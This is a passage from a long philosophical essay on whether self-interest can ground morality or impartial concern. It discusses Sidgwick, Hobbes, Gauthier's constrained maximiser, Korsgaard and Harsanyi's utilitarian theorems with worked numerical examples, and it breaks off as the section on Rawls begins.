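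This left Sidgwick with what he called the dualism of practical reason. *Sidgwick's Ethics* (Skelton, 2025) describes it as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality". Skorupski notes in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that Sidgwick examined three methods of ethics but grounded only two of them in practical reason. The third, intuitionism, relies on the rules of ordinary morality, and he found none of these rules clear and precise enough to serve as first principles.

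Suppose again that Smith can prevent a burn of 10 units to Jones at a loss of 1 unit to himself. Benevolence requires him to get up and egoism requires him to stay in his chair, and Sidgwick could not say that either requirement was less rational than the other. He did not think such conflicts were rare. In the closing chapter of *Methods of Ethics*, he concedes that utilitarianism is stricter than ordinary morality in demanding that people sacrifice their private interests, and that a utilitarian who breaks a common moral rule for the general good will also face public disapproval. If nothing reconciles the two principles, reason cannot settle conflicts between them, and we are left to act on whichever non-rational impulse is stronger. Smith will get up if his sympathy is stronger than his laziness, but he would be no less reasonable if he stayed in his chair. A God who rewarded the dutiful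 would remove the conflict by putting duty in everyone's self-interest, but Sidgwick did not think ethics could establish that such a God exists.

Paytas tries to rescue the derivation of benevolence, but he has to answer others as well as egoists. Parfit and the British philosopher Roger Crisp, who follow Sidgwick on much else, accept that everyone's welfare is part of universal good. They still deny that a person must give equal weight to all of it, because they think his relationships to the people concerned also matter. So even if Nagel is right that pain is bad, period, an impartialist still has to show that a person must give everyone's welfare equal weight.

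### "There is no cosmic perspective"

The Wayward Axolotl answers Harris much as Sidgwick's egoist would. It argues that a burn is bad for the person whose hand it is, and its author is indifferent to what happens to Harris's hand. When Harris calls an outcome better because fewer things suck, The Wayward Axolotl objects that there is nobody for whom it is better. On this view, only individuals judge outcomes, each from their own perspective, and there is no "cosmic perspective" from which anyone adds them up. A group can agree to work towards an outcome that benefits all its members, which gives that outcome a collective value, but the members agree for selfish reasons.

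The complaint that nobody experiences total welfare is a fair one against Harris's argument, and Korsgaard also rejects such totals. But a country's total wages rise and fall even though nobody earns the total. If nobody experiences total welfare, then it is nobody's own welfare, but people may still have a reason to care about it.

In any case, Smith does not need to add anything up to ask whether he should help Jones, because there is only one burn. The egoist has to explain why that burn gives Smith no reason to get up. The absence of a cosmic spectator does not explain it, because Nagel's claim was about a reason that Smith himself has.

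Butler's distinction between who has a desire and what the desire is about also poses a problem for the claim that value is always value for someone. The blog's author would care about Harris's hand if Harris were a friend and would want it burned if he were an enemy. Neither attitude need be about the author's own welfare. Someone who rejects the cosmic perspective can therefore be a partial agent, or even an impartial one who regards impartiality as just something he wants. To be an egoist, he must also believe that only his own welfare gives him reasons, and the lack of a cosmic perspective is no evidence for that.

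### Hobbes and the Foole

Even if each person has only his own good to pursue, morality could still be a set of terms that everyone benefits from accepting. Sidgwick notes that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to base morality on this kind of egoism and thought that social order could have no other firm basis. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in fear of one another, and that they all do better if they make and keep agreements, which he called covenants.

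It is hard to explain why an egoist would keep an agreement. Suppose Smith and Jones agree to watch each other's stoves, Jones in the morning and Smith in the afternoon. Jones does his shift. By noon Smith has had the whole benefit of the agreement and has only his own shift left to do, so why should he turn up? Hobbes describes a character, the Foole, who believes that there is no such thing as justice and that it is reasonable to break a covenant whenever this is to one's advantage.

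Hobbes replies that the Foole is taking a bad gamble. Nobody can survive alone, and anyone who declares that he may reasonably break his word can find allies only if they misjudge him. He cannot foresee such mistakes, so he should not stake his safety on them. If he breaks a covenant and benefits, he has been lucky, but breaking it was still unreasonable.

This is good advice for someone who announces his principles or cheats often. It is less convincing for a Foole who keeps his opinions to himself and cheats only when the gain is large and nobody is likely to find out. He has to weigh the risk each time, and sometimes it will be worth taking.

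### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer this quieter Foole in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked what kind of person it is in your interest to be, instead of which acts are in your interest. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for himself given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he believes to be constrained maximisers too, even when he could gain by cheating them, but not with people he expects to cheat. He will do his afternoon shift even if Jones has already done the morning and nobody would ever know that he had skipped it, so he is not merely protecting his reputation.

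The argument depends on how well people can read one another. Gauthier assumed that they are "translucent", which means that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Suppose that two people meet and receive these payoffs, with Smith's given first:

| | Jones cooperates | Jones defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Smith cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Smith defects** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

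Whatever Jones does, Smith gets 1/3 more by defecting. But both of them get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Let $r$ be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Let $p$ be the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate. Let $q$ be the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet, by recognising the other's disposition while hiding his own. In all other meetings both people defect and get 1/3.

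A constrained maximiser can therefore count on 1/3, with two adjustments. With probability $rp$ he meets another constrained maximiser and they cooperate, which gains him 1/3. With probability $(1-r)q$ he meets a straightforward maximiser who exploits him, which loses him 1/3. His expected payoff is

$$E_{\text{constrained}} = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}rp - \tfrac{1}{3}(1-r)q.$$

A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3. With probability $rq$ he exploits someone and gets 1 instead, a gain of 2/3, so his expected payoff is

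$$E_{\text{straightforward}} = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}rq.$$

It pays to be a constrained maximiser if the first payoff is larger than the second. Subtracting 1/3 from both and multiplying by 3 gives

$$rp - (1-r)q > 2rq, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad \frac{p}{q} > \frac{1+r}{r}.$$

If half the population are constrained maximisers, $r$ is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3. The chance of mutual recognition must then be more than three times the chance of being exploited. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, for example, a constrained maximiser can expect about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If $p$ falls to 0.5 and $q$ stays the same, the constrained maximiser can expect only about 0.38, which is less than the straightforward maximiser's 0.40.

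The condition is harder to meet when cooperators are rare. If nine people in ten are constrained maximisers, the ratio has to exceed about 2.1, but if only one in ten is, it has to exceed 11. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, cheats in the second population must succeed less than one time in eleven. In a society almost entirely of straightforward maximisers, nobody has a self-interested reason to be the first to change.

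So Gauthier's answer to the Foole works only where many people already cooperate and are good at recognising one another. The encyclopedia's doubt that other people can see a person's motives amounts to a suspicion that $q$ is high. Straightforward maximisers also have an incentive to raise $q$ by learning to look trustworthy, while constrained maximisers have an incentive to get better at detecting them. Gauthier's argument doesn't establish which group will do better.

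### People with nothing to trade

Like the drowning stranger, a toddler reaching for the stove cannot return a favour or retaliate. Smith has a reason to stop her if she is Jones's daughter and Jones will be grateful, or perhaps if she will grow up to be a useful neighbour. This reason is weaker if she is an orphan, and may disappear if she is also terminally ill. Yet most people think a young child's helplessness makes her claim on us stronger, if it makes any difference at all.

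Animals are worse off. Hobbes thought we cannot make covenants with them because they do not understand us and cannot accept terms. Gauthier acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. An egoist might still be kind to a dog because he is fond of it or because its owner would object to cruelty, but the agreement does not protect a stray that nobody likes.

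Gauthier's argument about future people is that generations overlap, so each has to deal with the next, which will have to deal with the one after that. This may protect a forest that our children will want to inherit in good condition, but it offers much less protection against a waste dump that will leak in three hundred years. Nobody now alive will meet the people it harms, and any pressure on their behalf would have to pass back through about a dozen generations, most of whom could ignore the dump without being any worse off.

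Among people who can trade, how much each gets also depends on how useful they are to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would profit more from helping the local opera society refurbish its hall than from giving to famine relief in Africa. An egoist would have to rank the opera hall as the more important duty. He could accept this and the other results and conclude that ordinary morality is mistaken. But then he is recommending a replacement for it and can no longer claim that agreement explains the morality we have.

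### Is a constrained maximiser still self-interested?

A constrained maximiser still has a self-indexed value function. He would most like to exploit Jones, with mutual cooperation second, and he does not care for its own sake how Jones fares. But he does not always choose the available act that ranks highest for him. A partial agent may cooperate with Jones because she prefers the outcome in which Jones does well. If Jones became too ill to offer anything in return, she would still have some desire to keep Jones's hand off the stove, but a constrained maximiser would not.

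It is less clear that a self-interested agent can rationally keep his word. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. This does not seem true in general. A man may benefit from becoming someone who takes revenge however much it harms him, if everyone knows this about him and so nobody dares to cross him. But if someone crosses him anyway, it hardly follows that he would be rational to ruin himself in revenge. Smith is in a similar position at noon. His disposition won him Jones's help in the morning, but working the afternoon shift would only reduce his own welfare.

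Gauthier could reply that if Smith reconsiders at noon, he was never a constrained maximiser, and Jones might well have noticed this and refused to help him. This gives Smith a good reason to want to be someone who does not reconsider, but it gives him no self-interested reason to do the shift if he finds at noon that he *can* reconsider.

The encyclopedia entry raises a related problem for egoists who think it is in their interest to convert to a non-egoist morality. Such a person could still call himself an egoist, in the sense that he converted on egoist grounds. But if the conversion is real, he can no longer refuse a sacrifice just because it won't benefit him, so it may be safer for him to remain an egoist and cooperate most of the time. Gauthier's agent runs less of this risk because he only joins arrangements from which he expects to gain, though his side of a bargain can require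 a far greater sacrifice than he expected.

### The wrong explanation

Shaver thinks that even if Gauthier's calculations always showed that self-interest recommends exactly the acts morality requires, egoists would still be wrong about *why* those acts are right. Sidgwick regarded egoism as undefeated, but within a few decades British moral philosophers had largely stopped taking it seriously. Shaver thinks the best explanation is an argument he calls the grounds objection, which Prichard made central and E. F. Carritt, W. D. Ross and A. C. Ewing repeated in slightly different forms. He admits, however, that few later writers gave it as their reason for ignoring egoism.

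Egoists hold that only benefit to the agent ultimately counts in favour of an act, but helping someone else or keeping a promise seems to count too. Egoists also hold that what *makes* an act right is always its benefit to the agent, and this also seems false. If Smith shouts a warning to Jones, an egoist has to say that shouting was right because it earned Smith some gratitude or preserved a useful neighbour. Most people would say that it was right because Jones was about to burn his hand. Ewing makes the same point about cruelty, arguing that even if hurting other people never increased one's own pleasure, that would not be the main reason why it is wrong.

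Prichard's own version was too strong, because he thought self-interest was irrelevant to what we ought to do. He said we may think that getting up in the morning will benefit us, but we do not think it is our duty unless there is some other consideration. An egoist can reply that she is talking about what we have reason to do, whether or not we call it a duty. If someone offers a reward for saving a drowning person, the reward is clearly a reason of some sort to save him. Ewing avoided this reply by accepting that our own happiness gives us reasons and claiming only that other things do too. He also answered egoists who count virtue as part of their own interest, suggesting that a man who decided everything by its effect on his own character would be a prig and not a saint.

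Egoists will naturally reply that the objection begs the question by assuming reasons they deny. Shaver thinks whether it does depends on what the egoist is trying to do. If he wants to vindicate our ordinary moral convictions by showing that being moral is in our interest, he fails even if it is, because those convictions include beliefs about why acts are right. If he doesn't want to vindicate them, he still needs an argument against the belief, which most people hold with confidence, that helping another person is in itself a reason to act. He might try to explain this belief away as a product of religion, emotion or evolution, and The Wayward Axolotl calls morality a "complex delusion" of selfish social animals. But evolution would explain at least as well why we care about our own future pain, so an egoist who relies on such an explanation has to say why it doesn't discredit his own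 principle too.

The philosopher Alison Hills raises another objection. Utilitarians and Kantians both believe that we have a reason to help those in need, but on such different grounds that Hills considers their agreement superficial. She concludes that they should suspend judgement about whether we have such a reason. Shaver replies that the two sides agree on more. For example, both think that the death of a person in need would be bad, and that this is part of the reason to help.

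A critic could also ask why a similar argument did not defeat utilitarianism. Prichard and Ross objected that utilitarians give the wrong explanation of why we should keep promises, yet many people are still utilitarians. Shaver answers that utilitarians are less vulnerable because they already accept that another person's welfare is a reason in itself. It is also more plausible that promises matter because keeping them is good for people in general than because keeping them is good for oneself.

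Shaver concedes that the grounds objection does not work against an egoist who does not share the intuitions behind it. It also does not remove Sidgwick's dualism, because Sidgwick already agreed that other people's happiness gives us reasons but could not show that those reasons outweigh the reasons of self-interest.

### Why means and ends are not enough

*The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) argues that doing what gets you what you want, which is rational, is not the same as maximising your own satisfaction. Many economists and philosophers assume that it is, which can make egoism look like common sense about means and ends. But the principle that we should take the means to our ends does not specify what our ends should be. If Smith most wants Jones to be safe, then by this principle he should get up. The encyclopedia entry likewise observes that if rationality consists in satisfying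 your preferences, an uncompensated sacrifice can be rational for someone who prefers to make it.

An egoist may answer that happiness is only the greatest possible satisfaction of the ends we already have, not an additional end. Korsgaard replies that a maximum does not include all its parts. When you add one acre of land to another, you still have both, but maximising your satisfaction usually means frustrating some of your desires for the sake of others. If you want a particular thing that will make you less happy overall, the egoist must explain why the total should take priority, and saying that the total is larger only restates the egoist's principle.

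Korsgaard rejects the idea that people never *really* want what would make them unhappy. If a woman is about to drink white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka, we can truthfully tell her that she doesn't want to drink it. But Korsgaard finds it laughable to say, in the same sense, that a heroin addict doesn't want heroin. If the idea were true, egoism would also no longer be a guide to action. People would always pursue their own happiness as they understood it, and could go wrong only by miscalculating. "You ought to see a dentist" would then be a prediction that you would go if you knew the facts, much like "he ought to be home by now".

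If egoism is to guide us, we must be able to go against it knowingly, and also to follow it when our desires conflict with it. Someone who fears the drill more than he wants to avoid toothache must be able to go to the dentist because he sees that it is better for him overall. Korsgaard argues that morality requires the same ability to act on the thought that one ought to. If she is right, egoists can no longer claim, as they often do, that their principle is more down to earth because it relies only on ordinary desires.

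Korsgaard also doubts that "satisfaction" can mean what egoists need it to mean. John Rawls used to tell his classes about a man going off to war who is offered a choice by the devil. Either his family will flourish while he hears that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he hears that they flourish. He will forget having chosen. If satisfaction is a pleasant feeling, the egoist should choose the second option, even though he loves his family and wants them to be well. If satisfaction is actually getting what he wants, he should choose the first, but then it is hard to see what is egoistic about the choice. Korsgaard thinks a distinctively egoistic principle would have to weigh desires by something like their intensity. That is a specific theory of what is good for people, and egoists need to defend it.

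Her argument does not show that egoism is incoherent, and it does little to refute Sidgwick's egoist, who never claimed to derive his principle from means and ends. He finds it self-evident that he should pursue his own happiness, which he understands as pleasure, so he would take the devil's second offer and accept that this sounds bad. But he cannot claim that only the moralist has to prove his principle. Sidgwick noticed that people generally demand more proof for the principle of aiming at everyone's happiness than for aiming at one's own. He saw no philosophical justification for this, since we can also ask why anyone should give up a pleasure now for a greater one of his own later.

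## Harsanyi: self-interest with an equal chance of being anyone

Sidgwick could find no argument that would move a careful egoist to pursue everyone's happiness rather than just his own. The economist John Harsanyi kept the egoist's motive but limited what he knows. Suppose someone must choose between two societies, cares only about how he will fare, and has an equal chance of being any member of the one he chooses. Harsanyi claimed that he would choose the society with the higher average utility. If that is right, self-interest combined with this kind of ignorance leads to the same choice as impartial concern.

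Harsanyi sketched this argument in 1953, returned to it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), and gave a fuller version in *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations* (1977). The 1955 paper also contains a separate theorem that gives a similar formula without a self-interested chooser.

### Measuring preferences with gambles

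Both theorems rely on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. "Utility" here is a number that summarises which gambles a person would accept, not a feeling. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to find it using fruit, but the same method works for burns.

Suppose Jones prefers no burn to a mild burn, and a mild burn to a severe one. We give "no burn" a utility of 1 and "severe burn" a utility of 0. We offer him a choice between a certain mild burn and a gamble with a chance $p$ of no burn and otherwise a severe burn. If he is indifferent when $p$ is 0.8, a mild burn has a utility of 0.8.

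We can also use this to work out what other gambles are worth to him. If Jones faces a coin toss between a mild burn and a severe one, we can replace the mild burn with a 0.8 chance of escaping unhurt, because he regards the two as equally good. The toss then gives him a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of no burn, so its utility is 0.4. We get the same number by averaging the utilities of the two outcomes, 0.8 and 0, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call this average the expected utility of the gamble.

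The substitution works only if Jones's preferences meet four conditions. He must be able to rank any two gambles. If he prefers one gamble to a second and the second to a third, he must prefer the first to the third. No outcome can be infinitely better or worse than another. Finally, adding the same chance of some further outcome to two gambles must not change which of them he prefers. Critics most often reject this last condition, called independence.

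The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiply all of Jones's utilities by ten, or add five to each, they still describe the same preferences. This doesn't matter when we study Jones alone, but it is a problem when we want to add his utilities to Smith's.

### The impartial observer

The economist William Vickrey had a similar idea in 1945. He imagined someone choosing between economies with an equal chance of being any member of the one he chose. Vickrey's chooser doesn't know what his income will be, but he judges every income by his own tastes. From 1955 onwards, Harsanyi instead required the observer to judge each person's position by that person's tastes. If Smith hates cooking, an observer who loves it should not count a large kitchen as a benefit of being Smith.

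Harsanyi's 1953 version took up two pages and contained no symbols. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, sets out the assumptions that the argument needs. A simplified derivation runs as follows:

1. Let $(x,i)$ stand for being person $i$ in outcome $x$, with $i$'s tastes as well as $i$'s circumstances. The observer can rank any two such pairs, even when they involve different people.
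2. The observer's preferences over these pairs, and over gambles between them, obey expected utility theory. So there is a utility function $v(x,i)$ that represents them.
3. To judge an outcome morally, the observer treats it as a gamble with a $1/n$ chance of being each of the $n$ people in it. Its value is therefore
$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(x,i).$$
4. When the observer compares two prospects that he would face as the same person $i$, he adopts $i$'s own preferences. So $v(x,i)$ must rank $i$'s prospects exactly as $i$ does, which makes it one of the utility functions that represent $i$'s preferences. Call it $u_i(x)$.
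5. Substituting this into step 3 gives
$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x).$$

The observer adds up people's utilities because the rules for evaluating gambles require it, not out of benevolence. If the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the highest average utility also has the highest total. So if $u_i$ measures how well person $i$ fares, the observer ranks outcomes the same way as an impartial agent who adds up everyone's welfare.

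Suppose Smith, Jones and Brown share a kitchen and need a new stove. Policy A is to buy a fast one. Smith and Jones would love it, but Brown has poor eyesight and would often burn himself. Policy B is to buy a slow, safe one. Assume for now that we can measure their utilities on a common scale:

| | Smith | Jones | Brown | Observer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
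| **Policy B** | 6 | 6 | 5 | about 5.7 |
| **Preferred policy** | A | A | B | A |

When they know who they are, Smith and Jones choose the fast stove and Brown chooses the safe one. The observer has two chances in three of gaining 3 units from the fast stove and one chance in three of losing 2, so he chooses it. A chooser who considered only the worst position would choose the safe stove, but Harsanyi attacked that rule. Brown still prefers the safe stove and would need a further reason to accept the observer's choice.

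### Where the impartiality comes from

Harsanyi gave only a brief argument for the equal chances. He equated an impersonal judgement with one made in complete ignorance of one's own position, and that ignorance with having the same chance of every position. Mongin thinks neither move is logically compelling, and that the move from ignorance to equal chances is especially easy to criticise. It relies on the principle of insufficient reason, by which possibilities are treated as equally likely when we know nothing that favours one over another. But someone who knows nothing about his position could guess that the chances are unequal. If the observer thought he was 80 per cent likely to be Brown, his expected utility would be 4.2 from the fast stove and 5.2 from the safe one, and he would choose B.

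A defender can give up the appeal to ignorance and stipulate equal chances, on the grounds that a moral judgement should treat everyone alike. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find the principle plausible as an expression of impartiality. This is a reasonable way to model a moral judgement, but it means we have added the impartiality ourselves. The observer's self-interest determines how he weighs gains against losses, and the equal chances ensure that he gives nobody special treatment. Mongin would prefer to start without equal treatment and see whether it follows. It does not follow in his version, where observers form their own probabilities. Each observer still adds up utilities, but the weights can be unequal and can differ between observers.

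The theorem shows that an egoist would choose as an impartial person does if he had an equal chance of being anyone. Actual egoists know who they are, so the theorem doesn't show that they are committed to impartiality.

### A theorem without a self-interested chooser

Harsanyi's other result, the aggregation theorem, does not ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences obey expected utility theory.
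- The moral or social ranking of prospects also obeys expected utility theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

The conclusion is that the social ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i(x), \qquad a_i > 0.$$

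It may seem surprising that such modest premises lead to addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof relies on a comparison that we can restate with two people and two stoves. Smith and Jones are each about to burn a hand, and we can choose between two ways of using a fair coin. In the first, heads saves both of them and tails saves neither. In the second, heads saves only Smith and tails saves only Jones. Each man has a half chance of being saved either way, so if each cares only about his own hand, the Pareto principle implies that the two tosses are equally good. Since the social ranking obeys expected utility theory, it follows that

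$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{both}) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{neither}) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{only Smith}) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{only Jones}).$$

If we set the value of saving neither at zero, saving both is worth exactly as much as saving Smith plus saving Jones, with no bonus for treating them equally. Someone who values equality for its own sake should object here, because the first toss always leaves the two men in the same condition and the second never does. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for risky prospects.

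The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. A partial Smith might give Jones's welfare one tenth of the weight he gives his own. If utilities measure welfare, his ranking is given by a weighted sum with weights of 1 and 0.1, and it satisfies the premises about the social ranking. Harsanyi's 1955 proof used an even weaker Pareto principle, on which two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. A purely self-indexed Smith satisfies that principle too, with a weight of 1 on himself and 0 on everyone else.

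To get equal weights, we have to add the swap test as a premise. Suppose Smith has a utility of 9 and Jones has 3, and then they swap. If the swap makes no difference, then $9a_S + 3a_J = 3a_S + 9a_J$, so the two weights are equal. The formal statement in *Measure of Morality* (2025) also adds impartiality as a separate condition. This condition is needed because multiplying all of Smith's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten gives the same social ranking. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), the theorem could not guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities were independently meaningful.

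According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which prompted later writers to produce various other proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the difficulty to an unstated assumption that we can combine any outcome for one person with any outcome for another. They consider this assumption harmless in ethics, where we can discuss merely possible cases. Other recent work relaxes the premises. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), the social ranking stays close to a weighted sum when it nearly satisfies the Pareto principle, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) deals with people who cannot rank every pair of risky options. These results make the theorem more robust, but they don't give an egoist a reason to adopt the social ranking as his own.

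### Comparing one person's utility with another's

In the stove table, we assumed that the utilities were on a common scale. Suppose we multiply Brown's utilities by ten, so that he gets 30 from the fast stove and 50 from the safe one. His preferences haven't changed, but the average is now 16 for A and about 20.7 for B, so the observer chooses B. We can't trust either answer until we know how a unit of Brown's utility compares with a unit of Smith's.

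In the observer theorem, the observer settles this by deciding, for example, whether he would rather be Brown, who has a safe stove, or Smith, who has the same stove but dislikes it for being slow. Harsanyi thought such judgements could be objective. If two people have opposite preferences, we can look for the psychological causes and estimate how they affect the satisfaction each person gets. Imagining being Brown then means asking what it would be like to live under the causes that shaped his tastes. With enough knowledge of psychology, all observers would give the same answer.

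Mongin sees an advantage in this approach, because if the observer had to become Brown completely, it would be unclear whether any of the observer remained to have a preference. But he denies that knowledge would produce agreement. He adapts La Fontaine's fable about a rich, anxious banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker. Both may understand exactly what each life is like, and the banker may still prefer the shoemaker's life while the shoemaker prefers the banker's. If observers can disagree in this way, each has his own comparisons and his own utilitarian formula, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

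In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends interpersonal comparisons of utility using Francis Edgeworth's older idea of the just perceivable increment of happiness. We could treat the smallest improvement a person can notice as one unit and count the units between two conditions. But this makes sensitive people count for more. If Smith can distinguish twice as many degrees of pleasure in a warm bath as Jones can, the method implies that the bath does Smith twice as much good, which is not obviously true.

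Harsanyi also argued that a rational and impartial person will act *as if* she had made such comparisons, just as a rational gambler acts as if she had assigned probabilities. He may well be right, but two people could act on very different comparisons and both be consistent.

However, we can make some comparisons between people. Nobody seriously doubts that a severe burn is worse for Jones than getting out of a chair is for Smith. Rough comparisons are often enough. In the table, Smith and Jones together gain 6 units from the fast stove and Brown loses 2, so A has the higher total unless a unit of Brown's utility is worth more than three of theirs. An observer who is sure that it isn't can choose without knowing the exact ratio.

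### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Even with a common scale, a sum of utilities may not be a sum of welfare. The economist Amartya Sen pressed this objection against Harsanyi from the 1970s, and John Weymark developed it in 1991. They saw no reason to assume that the numbers expected utility theory uses to describe a person's choices between gambles also measure how well that person's life goes, which is what utilitarians want to add up.

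Suppose we could measure welfare directly and found that everyone's utility was the square root of their welfare. One policy gives Smith 16 units of welfare and Jones none, and another gives them 7 each. The unequal policy produces more total welfare (16 units rather than 14), so a utilitarian prefers it. But the observer prefers the equal policy, because it gives him a higher average utility (about 2.6 rather than 2). He is averse to risk, and each person's welfare is one of the prizes in his gamble, so his risk aversion makes him averse to inequality. Philosophers call the resulting view prioritarianism, because it gives priority to benefits for people who are badly off.

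Harsanyi's defenders could close the gap with a principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's Hypothesis, on which one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. The hypothesis implies that a comfortable life is no better than a coin toss between a life with twice as much welfare and a life with none. A prudent person would keep the comfortable life, so this seems implausible at first sight, as the philosopher John Broome admits.

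Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She replies that the objection presupposes a precise quantity called "welfare" that people could have measured before they had decision theory, and she doubts that there was one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her analogy of two boxes. We can tell which box is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Similarly, we may know that one life is better than another even if there is no fact about *how much* better. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make "how much" precise, not confusing utility with welfare.

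Her reply is persuasive for entire lives but less so for pains, because people seem able to compare changes in pain without thinking about gambles. Most of us would say that going from agony to a dull ache is a bigger improvement than going from a dull ache to comfort. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt showed how to construct a utility scale from such comparisons. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that Alt's scale and the gambling scale coincide when Harsanyi's theorem and a parallel theorem for Alt's scale both hold. But the paper traces the coincidence to an unexpectedly strong axiom in Harsanyi's theorem, so a critic who thinks the scales differ can reject that axiom.

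The Sen–Weymark objection weakens Harsanyi's utilitarianism more than it weakens the link between self-interest and impartiality. Adding up the square roots of people's welfare also passes the swap test, since the total is the same whichever person has the 16 units. An observer with an equal chance of being anyone and a common utility function will be impartial whatever his attitude to risk, though he may not be a utilitarian.

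People may not actually treat inequality as a kind of risk. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) reports a questionnaire experiment in which people ranked sets of payments, presented either as possible results of a gamble or as the incomes of different people. The rankings differed systematically between the two presentations, and the differences persisted across cultures. This suggests that many people care about something in a distribution of income that they don't find in a gamble. It doesn't refute Harsanyi, who was describing how we should form moral judgements.

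### Tossing a coin for a kidney machine

Suppose a hospital has one kidney machine, and Smith and Jones need it equally. The hospital could give the machine to Smith or toss a coin. The American economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that we may reasonably prefer the toss because it is fairer to give Jones a chance. But if it is equally good for either man to get the machine, expected utility theory implies that tossing the coin is exactly as good as giving the machine to Smith. Diamond therefore rejected the premise that the social ranking must satisfy independence.

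Harsanyi's observer is indifferent as well. If the hospital gives the machine to Smith, the observer has a half chance of being Smith and getting it. If the hospital tosses a coin, he still has a half chance of getting it, whoever he is.

In 1975 Harsanyi replied that he doubted lotteries make an allocation fairer, and that they would be unnecessary anyway because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given each child an equal chance of being each individual. This is not a good reply, because Jones could really have won the toss, but he had a chance of being Smith only in the observer's imagination. The same argument would also excuse a hospital that gave its scarce machines only to people called Smith.

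Broome's answer is better. He includes the method of allocation in the description of the outcome, so losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over. Expected utility theory then allows us to prefer the toss. But to keep the Pareto principle as well, we have to say that being passed over is worse for Jones than losing the toss, even though he goes without the machine either way.

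Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized utilitarianism and Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem*, change the theorem instead. They distinguish "accidents of birth", the imaginary risks about which person the observer will be, from "life chances", the real risks that people face. Harsanyi treated the two as interchangeable. Grant and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the principle that the observer adopts each person's preferences when imagining being that person. They require each person to satisfy independence for life chances, and the observer to satisfy it for accidents of birth. With a technical condition that rules out policies that are better for some people and worse for nobody, these assumptions lead to

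$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\phi_i\big(U_i\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the chance of being person $i$, $U_i$ is that person's own expected utility from the real risks, and $\phi_i$ is an increasing function that converts it into a value for the observer. If every $\phi_i$ is a straight line, we have Harsanyi's formula again. If each one rises less steeply as utility increases, the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth.

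To see how this works, let the machine be worth 1 to whoever gets it, with 0 for going without, and let $\phi$ be the square root for both men. The hospital's two options are then worth:

$$\text{Give it to Smith:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} = 0.5$$

$$\text{Toss a coin:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$$

This observer prefers the toss, as Diamond did, although she is still choosing for herself with an equal chance of being either man.

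The generalised formula also allows for people who feel differently about risk. Suppose Smith thinks a half chance of a whole cake is as good as half a cake for certain, but Jones thinks it is only as good as a third. An observer who thinks that any given share of cake is equally good for both men should prefer to face the gamble as Smith. Harsanyi's formula rules this out. If a whole cake has the same utility for both men, and no cake does too, then so must a half chance of a whole cake. Harsanyi would have to say that the observer is wrong about the shares, and that Jones with a third of a cake is as well off as Smith with half.

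These assumptions don't require the observer to favour the coin. If people hate living with risk but she doesn't mind imaginary risks about who she will be, she may prefer a society in which everyone's fate is settled by the time they are born. Two equally self-interested observers, each with an equal chance of being anyone, can therefore disagree about whether the hospital should toss a coin.

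## Rawls: self-interested parties behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi's observer gambles on who he will be. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1971) put his choosers in a similar position but argued that they would refuse to gamble and would choose principles that protect whoever ends up worst off.

### The original position

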